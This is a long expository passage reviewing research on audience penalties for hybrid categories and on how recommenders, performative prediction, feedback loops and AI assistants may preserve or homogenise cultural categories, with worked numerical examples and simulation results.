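Most of these researchers saw only outcomes, such as ratings or sales, and had to assume that the audience was thinking about categories. Tyulyupo and Kovács (2026), in *Categorical Engagement and the Contingent Nature of Typicality Effects*, observed people as they searched. Each participant described an idea for a business, such as a wine store with a tasting area, and then looked for its competitors in a database of more than 500,000 companies. Participants could filter by 747 industry categories, type keywords, or do both. The final sample had 567 participants, whose searches returned 76,814 company listings. GPT-4o scored each company from 1 to 100 on how typical it was of the most common industry on its results page. These scores correlated at 0.72 with average human ratings.

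Typical companies had an advantage only when people searched with the industry filter and no keywords. In those searches, the model's coefficient on typicality was 0.010 per point. A company one standard deviation above the mean therefore had about 1.8 times (e^0.58) the odds of selection of a company one standard deviation below it, a gap of 58 points. In other searches the coefficient was 0.002, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Typicality in a company's other industries had no effect once the model included typicality in its main industry.

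The advantage also depended on how well the industry suited the searcher's purpose. Tyulyupo and Kovács illustrate this with a gin-tasting venue that is partly a museum. A person who prefers bars but is looking under "museums" will probably choose a standard museum instead. Under "bars", the same person compares places on their merits, so the venue has a fair chance even though it is as unusual for a bar as it is for a museum.

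To measure fit, they averaged the similarity between the embedding of a participant's idea and the embeddings of all the companies in the industry. In searches by industry, the estimated effect of each point of typicality was 0.027 − 0.061 × fit. For the same two companies, the typical one's odds of selection compare with the atypical one's as follows:

| Fit between idea and industry | Odds of the typical company relative to the atypical one |
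|---|---|
| 0.18 (one standard deviation below the mean) | 2.5 times |
| 0.26 (the mean) | 1.9 times |
| 0.34 (one standard deviation above the mean) | 1.4 times |
| 0.44 | equal |

Tyulyupo and Kovács conclude that high fit neutralises typical companies' advantage. By this arithmetic, the advantage shrinks steadily as fit rises but vanishes only near 0.45, the highest fit they recorded, so a searcher with an ordinary grasp of the categories still favours typical companies.

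Although the comparisons were within the same person, participants chose their own search methods, so keyword searches may have differed from industry searches in other ways. Looking for competitors is also different from looking for a film. The researchers doubt that the contrast would appear in well-established systems such as literary genres, where readers may have no real alternative to searching by category.

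### Audiences whose tastes change

Tastes for mixtures can shift within a few years. Chae, Demetry and colleagues (2025), in *From confusion to fusion*, studied the spread of gourmet food trucks, whose menus combined cuisines. According to Temple University's Translational Research Center (2025), the study used yearly counts of trucks in seven American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2014 and Yelp ratings for 34,727 ordinary restaurants. As trucks became more common in an area, diners there gave higher ratings to restaurants that served a wider range of cuisines.

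The cause could run the other way, since food trucks would also multiply in cities where diners were already developing a taste for fusion. To test this, the researchers added an experiment, with predictions and analysis fixed in advance. People who read a story about a fusion food truck rated imaginary restaurants with diverse menus more highly than a control group did, so exposure to one kind of mixture can raise the value people put on others. The experiment cannot show how much of the ten-year change came from trucks, but it makes a permanent penalty less plausible. The change also came from people outside the restaurant trade, much as the meme that helped spread "Old Town Road" came from outside country radio.

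*Categorical Atypicality and Evaluation Accuracy*, by Wang and Liu, used a large sample of earnings forecasts by American stock analysts. Forecasts are a useful test because firms later report their earnings, so the error can be measured, as it can't be for film ratings. Atypical firms did not necessarily get poor forecasts. Analysts who covered an unusual mix of firms tended to forecast the atypical ones more accurately than other analysts did. They may have learned from that mix, or people with a talent for odd firms may have sought it out. Either way, atypical firms could be evaluated by people other than the specialists whose neglect Zuckerman described in 1999.

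Goldberg, Hannan and Kovács (2015), in *What Does It Mean to Span Cultural Boundaries?*, distinguished liking variety from liking atypical work. They found that people who value both variety and typicality resist spanning most. For example, someone who prides themselves on knowing good opera and good hip-hop may have little patience for a hip-hop opera.

### Applying the conditions to AI systems

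The four conditions come from research on how audiences evaluate producers, so applying them to recommenders and assistants is an inference. Suppose a platform files every song under a fixed menu of genres. The menu is a bounded system, and the platform is a third party. A country-rap song meets the other two conditions because it is a single product that spans categories at once, so all four point toward harm. The platform could change two of them by accepting new tags and letting artists choose their own. A musician who records country for some years and then rap would face less risk, even under the fixed menu.

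When a recommender learns similarity from behaviour, listeners never see a song's position in the embedding, so its mixed character may not be salient to them, which should weaken the penalty. But artists cannot see or correct that position either, and Ahn and colleagues found that producers do better when they control how audiences learn of their spanning. Hidden similarity therefore removes both a source of harm and a source of benefit, and which matters more is an empirical question. The answer also depends on the labels platforms use, because a genre name above a row of suggestions can make categories salient again.

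Hiding a label from users does not remove its influence from the training data. A wine recommender trained on the critics' non-blind ratings would predict lower scores for wineries with several styles, even if its customers never saw a style or a producer's name. One trained on the blind ratings would not learn that extra penalty. Old data raise a similar problem, since a restaurant recommender trained only on ratings from 2005 would underrate fusion cooking in a city where food trucks had since changed diners' tastes.

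The way people ask for things may matter as much as the way a system stores them. Opening a page called "Westerns" resembles a search by industry in Tyulyupo and Kovács's experiment. Asking an assistant for "something funny with outlaws" resembles a search by keyword, where typicality made no detectable difference. The analogy is weakest for genre rows that a platform shows to people who did not ask for them, because Tyulyupo and Kovács studied categories that searchers chose and left open whether imposed categories have the same effect.

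Hybrids could face a smaller penalty when categories are built around purposes rather than genres. *Feature-based vs. goal-based categories*, a study of commercial music, supports the idea that spanning categories defined by shared features can make a product ambiguous, while spanning categories defined by listeners' goals can make it look versatile. For example, a song that belongs on playlists for both running and cooking may seem useful.

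The work of Goldberg and colleagues exposes a weakness in the toy embedding, where a listener at (0.71, 0.71) gave the country-rap hybrid its highest score. That point could represent a fan of country rap or someone who plays pure country and pure rap equally but dislikes blends of the two. The system would recommend the hybrid to both listeners. The second would skip it, and unless the system learned to tell them apart, those skips would also lower its estimate of how much the fan would like the song.

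## Formal models of how prediction could preserve categories

A recommender can keep hybrid works hidden even when nobody dislikes them. Formal models identify several ways this could happen and the conditions needed for it to last. The models are simplified, so how well their results apply to real platforms depends largely on how realistic their assumptions are.

### How a hybrid stays hidden

In the toy embedding, the country-rap hybrid scored 0.71 with a listener who plays only country, below the pure country songs' score of 1, but it ranked first for a listener who likes both genres. Each ranking matches that listener's taste. A better hybrid could also rank first for the country fan. Scaling up both of a song's coordinates by the same factor raises its score with every listener, so the vector's length can represent quality. The hybrid's vector would have to be about 41% longer (1 ÷ 0.71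 ≈ 1.41) to match the pure country song's score.

The ranking goes wrong when the system misjudges the listener's tastes. Someone with mixed tastes who has heard only country on the service has the same listening history as a country fan. The system puts this person at (1, 0), scores the hybrid at 0.71 and offers more country. If the listener likes country well enough to keep playing it, each play adds to a history that matches a country fan's.

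Selective data can hide a hybrid in the same way. Suppose listeners click on specialist songs 10% of the time and would click on a certain hybrid 12% of the time, but the system initially estimates 6% for the hybrid. If the system shows only the item with the highest estimate, it never shows the hybrid and never collects the clicks that would correct the error. A million more showings would improve its estimates for the specialists but not for the hybrid, so Leek is right that more data does not help in this case.

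A little exploration (showing items whose appeal is uncertain to learn about them) fixes this when there is only one hybrid to test. If the system gives the hybrid 1% of 100,000 showings, those 1,000 showings should produce about 120 clicks. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 1,000), or about one percentage point, so the new estimate will usually fall between 10% and 14%. But if 1,000 untested hybrids share those 1,000 showings, each appears once, and a single click or skip reveals almost nothing. The system could pool the results of similar songs, but then an outstanding hybrid would get the average score of its group.

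### Predictions that help to make themselves true

The 6% estimate was wrong, and a fair trial would show that. A prediction that has changed the outcome is harder to detect. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it expects a default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the bank's records seem to confirm its judgment.

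One of the paper's examples, a biased coin, can easily be adapted to songs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that listeners would finish 60% of specialist songs and 40% of hybrids without the platform's influence. The platform gives better slots to songs with higher predicted finishing rates. For each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50%, the actual finishing rate rises or falls by 0.3 points.

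A model trained on the original data predicts 60% for specialists and 40% for hybrids. Once the platform uses it, the rates become 63% and 37%. Retraining on those figures moves the rates to 63.9% and 36.1%, and with further retraining they settle at about 64.3% and 35.7%. The predictions then match the outcomes, so an auditor who compared the two would find nothing wrong, even though the gap between specialists and hybrids has grown from 20 points to almost 29.

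Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it has helped to produce gives the same model again. A stable model need not have the lowest error. In this example, the lowest average squared error comes from predicting 75% and 25%, even though the real rates would then be 67.5% and 32.5%. These exaggerated predictions are less accurate, but they make listeners' behaviour easier to predict, which lowers the error by more than the inaccuracy raises it. An operator who searched for the lowest possible error would therefore widen the gap further than one who just kept retraining.

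"Performative Prediction" proves that retraining converges to a stable point if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model causes a sufficiently small change in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. Convergence alone does not establish lock-in. In the song example, listeners preferred specialists from the start, and feedback enlarged that existing difference.

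### Whether retraining recovers quality

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, found a more hopeful result for cases where the platform's influence is strong. Suppose that 10% of a song's click rate reflects its quality and 90% reflects the system's last prediction. Each new estimate is 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × the old estimate. Specialists with a quality of 10 and an estimate of 10 stay at 10. A hybrid with a quality of 12 and a starting estimate of 6 rises to 6.6, then 7.14, overtakes the specialists at the eleventh retraining, and continues toward 12. Hardt proved that even when the feedback is strong enough to make the predictions grow without limit, shrinking or rescaling them at each round recovers the ranking by quality, as long as the feedback is equally strong for every item.

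The proof assumes that every item keeps some chance of appearing, so it does not apply to a hybrid that the system never shows. It also ignores sampling error, which matters most for items that appear rarely. The ranking can also be permanently wrong if promotion helps some items more than others, a case that Hardt's equations also cover. An item settles at the part of its click rate that comes from quality, divided by 1 minus its feedback share. The specialists, with a feedback share of 0.9, settle at 1.0 ÷ 0.1 = 10. If good slots help the hybrid slightly less, giving it a feedback share of 0.85, it settles at 1.2 ÷ 0.15 = 8. It then stays below the specialists however often the system retrains, although its quality is higher.

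Hardt uses the term "stable signal" for the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, which can reflect things other than quality. If wine critics mark down wineries with several styles for reasons unrelated to the model, retraining will preserve that penalty just as it preserves real differences in the wine.

The same mathematics applies to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), a survey of the field, describes earlier proofs that guaranteed convergence if the share of generated text was small enough. In Hardt's model, a modest share of human text is enough. If a tenth of each round's data is fresh human text and the latest model generates the rest, the gap between the model and human writing shrinks by 10% a round. However, developers rarely throw old data away, and when they keep all of it, the gap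 shrinks far more slowly. With the same mix, the number of rounds must increase roughly a thousandfold to halve the gap. Hardt also treats human writing as a fixed target, so the result is less reassuring if people start to write like the models.

### Tastes that feed on themselves

In these examples, the platform's influence on a song lasts only as long as the platform promotes it. Changing what people like would have a longer-lasting effect. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a user's interest in an item, or in a category of items, as a number that changes each time the user sees that item or category. In this model, interests are degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started, toward extreme liking or extreme dislike.

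In the simplest version of the model, a user's interest in an item after each showing is (1 + k) times the previous interest, plus a constant b. If k = 0.1 and b = 0, 20 showings turn an interest of 0.2 into about 1.35 and an interest of −0.2 into about −1.35, so a slight preference becomes a strong one. If k is between −2 and 0, as it might be when repetition bores people, the interest settles toward a fixed level as the showings continue. Whether there is a problem therefore depends on the sign of k, which can only be determined by observing real users.

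Jiang and colleagues also proved a version with random changes. It assumes only that there is a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling. If the system keeps showing the item forever, the interest will exceed any level at some point. This "weak" degeneracy does not imply a lasting change in taste, because a taste that always drifts back to normal but is subject to random jumps of unlimited size also qualifies. For "strong" degeneracy, where the interest never comes back, the size of each change must be limited, and extreme interests must keep drifting outward on average.

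The paper then simulates one user and 100 items, with five items shown at each of 5,000 steps. Under every method except random choice, the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five. A system with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests caused faster degeneration than two standard methods that had to learn them by exploring, so greater accuracy does not protect against degeneration. A steady supply of new items stopped the degeneration under both exploring methods, but not under the perfect predictor. This matters for culture because new songs and films arrive all the time.

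The simulation assumes that interests always degenerate, so it can be used to compare how quickly this happens under different systems, but not to show that real tastes behave this way. It also models only one person. If a million users each narrowed to a different five items, individual diversity would collapse but collective diversity would survive. The simulation also treats items as independent, so hearing country and rap never makes the user more open to country rap. In real life, hybrid genres may gain much of their audience through this kind of exposure.

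### What creators choose to make

All these models take the catalogue as given, but musicians and film-makers also respond to what a platform promotes. In *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022), creators can place their work at any point in the embedding. The direction of the work's vector represents its genre, and the vector's length represents its quality. The platform shows each user the work with the highest match score. A creator's profit is the number of users won minus the cost of production, which is the length of the vector raised to a power β. A higher β makes costs rise more steeply with quality.

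Suppose one listener is at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). A pure song of length 1 scores 1 with its own listener. A hybrid scores 1 with both listeners only if it is at (1, 1), which has length √2.

| β | Cost of two pure songs, one for each listener | Cost of one hybrid that pleases both equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

The hybrid is the cheaper way to reach both listeners when β is below 2 and the more expensive way when β is above 2. The behaviour of competing creators also changes at β = 2 if the listeners' tastes are at right angles. For two equal groups of listeners whose tastes are at an angle θ to each other, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that all creators converge on one genre when β is below β* = 2 ÷ (1 − cos θ) and split between genres when it is above. This threshold rises from 2 at right angles to 4 at 60° and about 15 at 30°.

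Creators converge on a mixture of the two genres because they aim at a compromise between the two groups. Everyone makes country rap, and pure country and pure rap disappear. This reduces variety but does not disadvantage work that doesn't fit existing categories.

Above the threshold, hybrids can still do well. A rival could always make something slightly better than any fixed choice, so in equilibrium each creator picks at random from a range of works. With two creators and two audience groups whose tastes don't overlap, there is an equilibrium in which half of all works fall in the middle third of the range between the pure genres, and exactly pure works have zero probability. As the number of creators grows without limit, an equilibrium appears with only pure country and pure rap. If the groups' tastes overlap, each of the two genres leans toward one group but still offers something to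 the other. So in this model, hybrids disappear only when costs rise steeply, many creators compete and the audience groups have nothing in common.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also estimated thresholds from a public set of 100,000 film ratings by 943 people. The estimated threshold generally fell as they added dimensions to the embedding, and a lower threshold makes creators more likely to split into genres. A platform could therefore affect how much creators specialise by choosing the size of its embedding. The estimates draw on real viewers' ratings but don't include data on how studios behaved.

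The platform in this model has perfect information about every listener's taste, so it never hides a hybrid by mistake. The model also describes only the end point of competition and includes no history, so it can't show that a set of genres would survive after a better alternative became available.

### Beliefs that circulate through an assistant

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models lock-in in a group of N − 1 users and one AI, all estimating an unknown quantity. Each user takes repeated measurements with random error and combines them with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines the estimates of all the users. Each side discounts the other's stated confidence by a trust weight, where 0 means ignoring the other's estimate and 1 means taking it as seriously as one's own.

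The trouble comes from double counting. A user's estimate goes into the AI's next answer, and the user then treats that answer as independent evidence. The AI makes the same mistake about the users. Each round trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the confidence in old evidence by

(N − 1) × (the AI's trust in each user) × (each user's trust in the AI).

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the factor is 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81. After ten round trips, only 12% of the original echo remains. The group is more confident than it should be, but new measurements keep arriving and its estimate converges to the truth. With both weights at 0.11 the factor is 1.21, and after ten trips the echo is 6.7 times as strong as at the start. Confidence in old evidence then grows exponentially, while new measurements add to it only at a steady pace. Soon they hardly count, and the group is stuck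 with whatever the random errors of the early measurements suggested. Qiu and colleagues' theorem is that the group converges to the truth with certainty when the factor is at most 1, and with probability zero when it is greater than 1. (As printed, the formula refers to the users' private estimates, which would converge in any case, but the proof concerns their combined ones.)

"False" here means anything other than exactly the true value, so a group that settles on 10.1 when the true value is 10 has locked in a false belief. The theorem does not give the size of the error.

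Qiu and colleagues call the condition relatively weak, since 100 users need weights only slightly above 0.1. But they also observe that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' views, each of the 100 users has a weight of 0.01. The factor then equals the users' trust in the AI, so lock-in requires them to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The users in the model also never talk to one another. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from users, would counteract lock-in.

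The theorem's larger limitation for the question of culture is that it concerns beliefs about a quantity whose true value everyone can measure, not categories. There is no such value for whether a country-trap song is country, and people's judgments of borderline cases differ and change. By analogy, double counting might still matter for labels, though the proof does not cover this. If an assistant repeats its users' labels and they take this as outside confirmation, a disputed label could come to look settled.

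They also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. Each simulated person held a short opinion on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority saw the group's opinions and replied, and the simulated people then updated their opinions. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the group converged at about 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, for example, began in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

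The instructions probably produced part of this result. They described the authority as an expert, required the simulated people to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, and barred them from calling the issue complex. No new evidence arrived during the run. One model also simulated every participant, so they all shared its leanings. The simulation shows that the loop can make opinions converge when nothing opposes it. Qiu and colleagues used chat logs to investigate whether the loop also operates among real users.

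### Standard forms and new combinations

Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, accepts that AI makes work more uniform but argues that this can later produce more novelty. Specialised fields have their own vocabularies and formats, which makes it hard to borrow ideas from them. When AI puts everything into the same standard forms, people can combine ideas from different fields more easily. Ghafouri therefore expects a U-shaped path, in which diversity falls at first and then recovers as new combinations appear. The recovery depends on people selecting and reworking what the AI produces, and novelty keeps falling if they accept its output unchanged.

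In one of his examples, AI tools trained on successful films push scripts toward the same three-act structure. A writer can then fill the structure of a Western with characters from a science fiction epic and have the AI blend the dialogue.

Counting possible pairs shows when the argument could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten fields each have ten distinct forms, and that people can combine forms only within a field, which allows 450 pairs. If standardisation reduces each field to four forms but makes all forty compatible, there are 780 pairs. If it leaves only two forms in each field, again all compatible, there are 190. Ghafouri likewise argues that moderate standardisation helps recombination but extreme convergence destroys the pieces it needs. Counting pairs this way means treating them all as equally worthwhile, but he concedes that the new combinations may be shallow.

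His paper offers a framework without new data. He says it would be refuted if novelty fell and never recovered, or if it rose without falling first. The second outcome is easy to check, but the first is not, because he doesn't specify how long the delay could last and a defender could always say that the recovery is still to come. Even if he is right, the fall in variety is temporary only where people select and rework. He warns that the conditions for recovery may not arrive without intervention, and he wants policy to preserve varied data and models so that the loss does not become irreversible. His Western in space would still be a mixture of two old genres, at least until enough writers wrote them for audiences to treat them as a genre of their own.

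Organisation theorists use the term "category work" for naming and establishing such a genre. Phillips, Kalvapalle and Kennedy (2024), in *Beyond the Turing Test*, argue that generative AI can now take part in it. To do so, they say, a system must converse competently, produce new texts, and persuade people to accept its way of categorising things. Their main example is LaMDA, a Google chatbot that convinced one of the company's engineers that it was sentient and so belonged in the category of persons. One engineer changing his mind is weak evidence of a change in a category, which happens only when many people adopt the new usage.

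Phillips and colleagues' account of how people use AI is more helpful. An assistant that answers questions seems to have little influence in any one exchange, but it holds thousands of conversations at once, and patterns in its answers can shift how a whole population categorizes things. An AI that helps an expert with a defined task, such as reading X-rays, mostly works within existing categories. Phillips and colleagues expect stronger effects from AI that acts as a team member or a public influencer, though they admit that these cases are speculative. Their closest example of an influencer, the virtual pop star Hatsune Miku, runs on singing and animation software rather than AI.

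Grodal and colleagues published a reply alongside the essay, as did Hsu and Bechky. As Phillips and colleagues summarise them, both replies hold that generative AI differs less from earlier technologies than the essay claims. The disagreement affects what to expect from assistants, but neither position implies that categories will freeze. An assistant with millions of users could spread "country trap" as the name of a new genre as easily as it could keep filing the songs under rap. We can't tell from the mathematical models which is more likely, because they fix in advance what creators can combine. For example, a creator in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model can mix country and rap in any proportion, but can't add a third kind of music that the embedding has no dimension for.

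## Simulations of recommender feedback loops

Equations like Hardt's are easiest to follow with only a few items. A simulation can run the same feedback loop with thousands of people and items, and researchers can rerun it with different recommenders and keep everything else constant. Researchers use simulations largely because platforms rarely share data or let outsiders run experiments that last years. A simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, so the rules for how people choose and what they can choose from matter as much as the results.

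A typical simulation has five steps:

1. Researchers start with a real record of purchases, plays or ratings, or invent people and items with known tastes and features.
2. They train a recommender on the record.
3. Each simulated person chooses items. A set share of the choices, called the adoption rate, comes from the recommender's list, and a formula for the person's own preferences produces the rest.
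4. The program adds these choices to the record and retrains the recommender.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the researchers measure variety along the way.

### Overlap between users

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017), an influential early simulation study, models 100 people with fixed tastes and adds ten new items each round. The simulated people choose by weighing an item's appeal against its position on the list, rather than by an adoption rate. Position n has weight n^−0.8, so a person picks the tenth item over the first only if it appeals to them about 6.3 times as much.

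They compared six recommenders. One ranked items by popularity, one matched items' attributes to users, one relied on users' social contacts, and one learned embeddings through matrix factorization. The other two were baselines, one that ordered items randomly and an "ideal" one that had access to everyone's true tastes.

Chaney and colleagues measured the similarity between two people with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both have chosen divided by the number that at least one has chosen. If two people have each chosen ten songs and share five, the index is 5 ÷ 15 ≈ 0.33. The researchers paired each person with the most similar user according to the recommender, then compared the pair's index with what ideal recommendations would have produced.

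When Chaney and colleagues trained the recommenders only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then fell back. When they retrained them every round, every recommender except the random one pushed overlap above the ideal level. Overlap then kept rising, but people did not enjoy their choices correspondingly more. The people who lost the most enjoyment relative to the ideal generally overlapped the most with their partners. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with minority tastes may suffer most because a small embedding describes them poorly, much as the listener with mixed tastes looked like a country fan in the toy example.

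This result depends on how people are paired. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt the simulation and at first paired people by their true tastes, a difference of one line of code among hundreds. With this pairing, matrix factorization and attribute matching made people less alike than ideal recommendations did. That is plausible, since people with nearly the same tastes should often choose the same things. By contrast, pairing people whom the recommender treats alike tends to pick out the overlap that the recommender creates.

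Chaney and colleagues also paired people at random, which avoids this problem. Every recommender except the random one still raised overlap above the ideal level. Popularity ranking raised it the most and attribute matching the least. The evidence for a general rise in similarity is therefore stronger than the evidence linking similarity to lost enjoyment, which relies on the disputed pairs.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. Over those rounds, three recommenders suggested increasingly popular films and a shrinking share of the catalogue. The genre profiles of men and women converged, mostly because the women's profiles moved toward the initial average, which mainly reflected men because they had given three quarters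 of the ratings. Mansoury and colleagues point out that these profiles are the system's record of people's tastes, and that the tastes may not have changed.

### The Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally something is divided. It is the average difference between all pairs of amounts, divided by twice the mean amount. If a listener plays four artists five times each, the coefficient is 0. If the plays are 17, 1, 1 and 1, it is 0.6. It approaches 1 when one item out of many gets all the plays. A higher Gini coefficient therefore usually means less diversity.

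For individuals, however, simulations often leave out items the person has never tried, so the coefficient measures how evenly a person's plays are spread but not how many items they cover. A listener with ten plays each for two artists scores 0. If the same listener then tries three new artists once each, the score rises to 0.47, which looks like a loss of diversity even though the effective number of artists rises from 2 to about 3.1.

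### Two years of simulated shopping and listening

Some earlier studies found that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's less varied, as happened to Ana, Ben and Chloe. *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this pattern holds over time. It used Amazon purchases by 1,021 people across 1,448 items, and plays of 9,254 artists by 366 users of Last.fm, a service that logs what people listen to. The Amazon "items" appear to be product categories such as coffee, since the original data contain 939,082 products in 1,871 categories.

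Simulated people made as many choices each day as their real counterparts had. The recommender offered each person 20 items and was retrained monthly for 24 months. Barlacchi and colleagues tested adoption rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%, with five runs for each setting. They compared eight recommenders:

- ItemKNN suggests items that tend to occur alongside those a person has already chosen.
- BPR and NeuMF learn embeddings of people and items, NeuMF with a neural network.
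- NGCF, SpectralCF and SGL analyse the network of links between people and items.
- DeepFM and DCN-V2 also use information about users and items, such as age or product category.

The results depend on whether one compares adoption rates at the end of the two years or follows a single adoption rate through time:

| | Amazon | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|
| Individual diversity, higher adoption at the end | slightly higher for most recommenders | clearly higher for all |
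| Individual diversity, over time | falls steadily | falls, then levels off |
| Collective diversity, higher adoption at the end | generally lower | little change, often lowest at middle rates |
| Collective diversity, over time | falls, then slows | falls, then slows |
| Similarity between users, higher adoption at the end | higher, more than doubling for three recommenders | changes by 15% at most |
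| Similarity between users, over time | rises, then slows | almost flat |

SpectralCF had the largest collective effect on Amazon, where the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In a sample of products, coffee had 36% more purchases at 80% adoption than at 20%. Every other product in the sample had fewer, and purchases of electrical outlets fell by 86%. On Last.fm, the most popular artists gained almost no new listeners, but their existing fans played them more.

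A likely reason the recommenders differed is how much of the catalogue each one used from the start. In the initial accuracy tests on Amazon, SpectralCF recommended under 2% of the items, DCN-V2 about 4% and BPR about 7%, while the other five recommended between 39% and 71%. The three that recommended the fewest items were also the three that concentrated purchases most and more than doubled the similarity between users. Feedback may have increased the concentration, but these three were already close to showing everyone a list of bestsellers.

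*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier version of the same project. It uses the same basic framework and a different selection of the same Amazon data, so the two papers count as one line of evidence. At full adoption in the earlier version, LightGCN, another network-based recommender, raised similarity between users by up to 110%. MultiVAE, which compresses each person's history into a short code, also raised it sharply. NeuMF lowered it by up to 33%, and Item-KNN lowered it slightly. LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories. NeuMF was the most accurate of the seven recommenders tested, so better prediction did not require making users more alike.

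In the 2025 version, Barlacchi and colleagues concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity. They now call that increase illusory, because individual diversity fell under every recommender when they tracked it month by month.

This conclusion goes too far. Individual diversity fell at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows recommendations, so recommendations cannot explain the fall. After two years, people with high adoption rates still generally had more even consumption than people with low ones, especially on Last.fm. In this simulation, recommenders made individual consumption more even than it would otherwise have been, while something else made everybody's consumption less even over time.

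### How the simulated people choose

One possible explanation is the formula for people's own choices. It draws 40% of the options from items popular with everyone, 40% from the person's own past favourites and 20% from unfamiliar items. It then scores each option by its popularity, with a bonus for rare items and some random noise. Popularity counts for more when a person's past consumption is more uneven. Even with zero adoption of the recommender, this could create a second feedback loop, in which uneven consumption leads people to choose more popular items, which makes their consumption more uneven still.

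The fall in individual diversity may also partly reflect how it was measured. Trying new artists once can raise a listener's Gini coefficient, which registers as lower diversity even though the listener has added to their range. Neither explanation is certain, but either could account for some of the decline, so the downward trend by itself is weak evidence against recommenders.

The formula also has no term for genre or style. A country fan and a rap fan with equally uneven histories would give an unfamiliar rap song the same score, apart from the noise. Their choices still differ somewhat because of their past favourites, but neither can like a new song because of how it sounds. The simulation can therefore show how attention moves between popular and obscure artists, but is poorly suited to showing how people respond to a country-rap song.

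In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) simulated each shopper with a language model instead of a formula, using a profile based on that person's real Amazon purchases. They ran 15 rounds with nearly 5,000 shoppers for office products and over 19,000 for toys. They tested four recommenders. SASRec and Mamba4Rec scored individual items, while TIGER and OneRec were generative. The generative recommenders represented each item as a short series of codes and recommended items by predicting the next code, much as a language model predicts the next token.

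The range of categories in people's recommendations narrowed in most cases, but generally less with the generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec. For office products, the average overlap between two shoppers' lists ended at 0.223 with SASRec and 0.138 with Mamba4Rec, compared with 0.108 with TIGER and 0.064 with OneRec. For toys, TIGER had the lowest overlap, 0.014, but OneRec had the highest, 0.057. At one level of the toy category system, an entropy-based measure of variety in OneRec's recommendations stayed about 50% above its starting value.

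These shoppers are more realistic in one respect, because they respond to what a product is. But the same language model simulated all of them, and each had to pick one of five recommended items in every round. Real shoppers can search for something else or buy nothing, and either would weaken the feedback loop.

### New items and responsive creators

Barlacchi and colleagues use a fixed catalogue, which can make people look more alike over time even if their behaviour doesn't change. If two people have each tried a random 10% of the items, their expected Jaccard index is about 0.05. Once each has tried 30%, it is about 0.18. Because the index compares people's whole histories, this effect may account for some of the rise in similarity on Amazon. Comparisons between adoption rates at the same date are less affected.

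*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon, 2024) adds new items to the simulation and represents genre as a position on a number line. An item's value to a person is its quality minus the distance between its genre and the person's favorite genre. Recommenders based on past consumption drew people toward the same blockbusters, which made their average choices more alike but barely changed the range of genres each person consumed. This differs from the individual gains on Last.fm, possibly in part because this study measures range and the Last.fm study measures evenness.

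New items do not bring new genres, however. If country were at 0 on the line and rap at 1, country trap would be somewhere between them, and nobody could make music that needed a second dimension to describe it. Chaney and colleagues similarly drew the new items in every round from one distribution over the same 20 attributes.

Most simulations also leave out creators who respond to their audience. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) added them to a version of Chaney and colleagues' simulation in *T-RECS*. Each creator started with a wide range of work and moved toward whatever people had chosen in the previous round. Creators narrowed on average under every type of recommender, even one that ordered items at random, so the rule for how creators adapt must be enough to cause narrowing. The effect was stronger with popularity ranking and with recommendations based on social contacts.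 They note that each creator can narrow while creators as a group stay diverse.

They also point out that the Jaccard index can miss music becoming more alike. Suppose one person follows only a country singer and another only a rapper, and both artists drift toward the same sound. The index stays at 0 because the two fans still share no songs.

Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, had a language model rank documents such as product descriptions, news and debate texts. In each of 20 rounds, about 29% of the documents outside the top tenth were rewritten to resemble the top-ranked ones. The features of the top-ranked documents became a poorer guide to quality in all six subject areas, but the documents hardly became more alike. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the average rose by at most 0.014 in five areas and fell by 0.011 in the sixth. The rewriting instructions may explain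 much of this stability, because they required each document to keep its factual claims, whereas a musician who follows the market can change far more.

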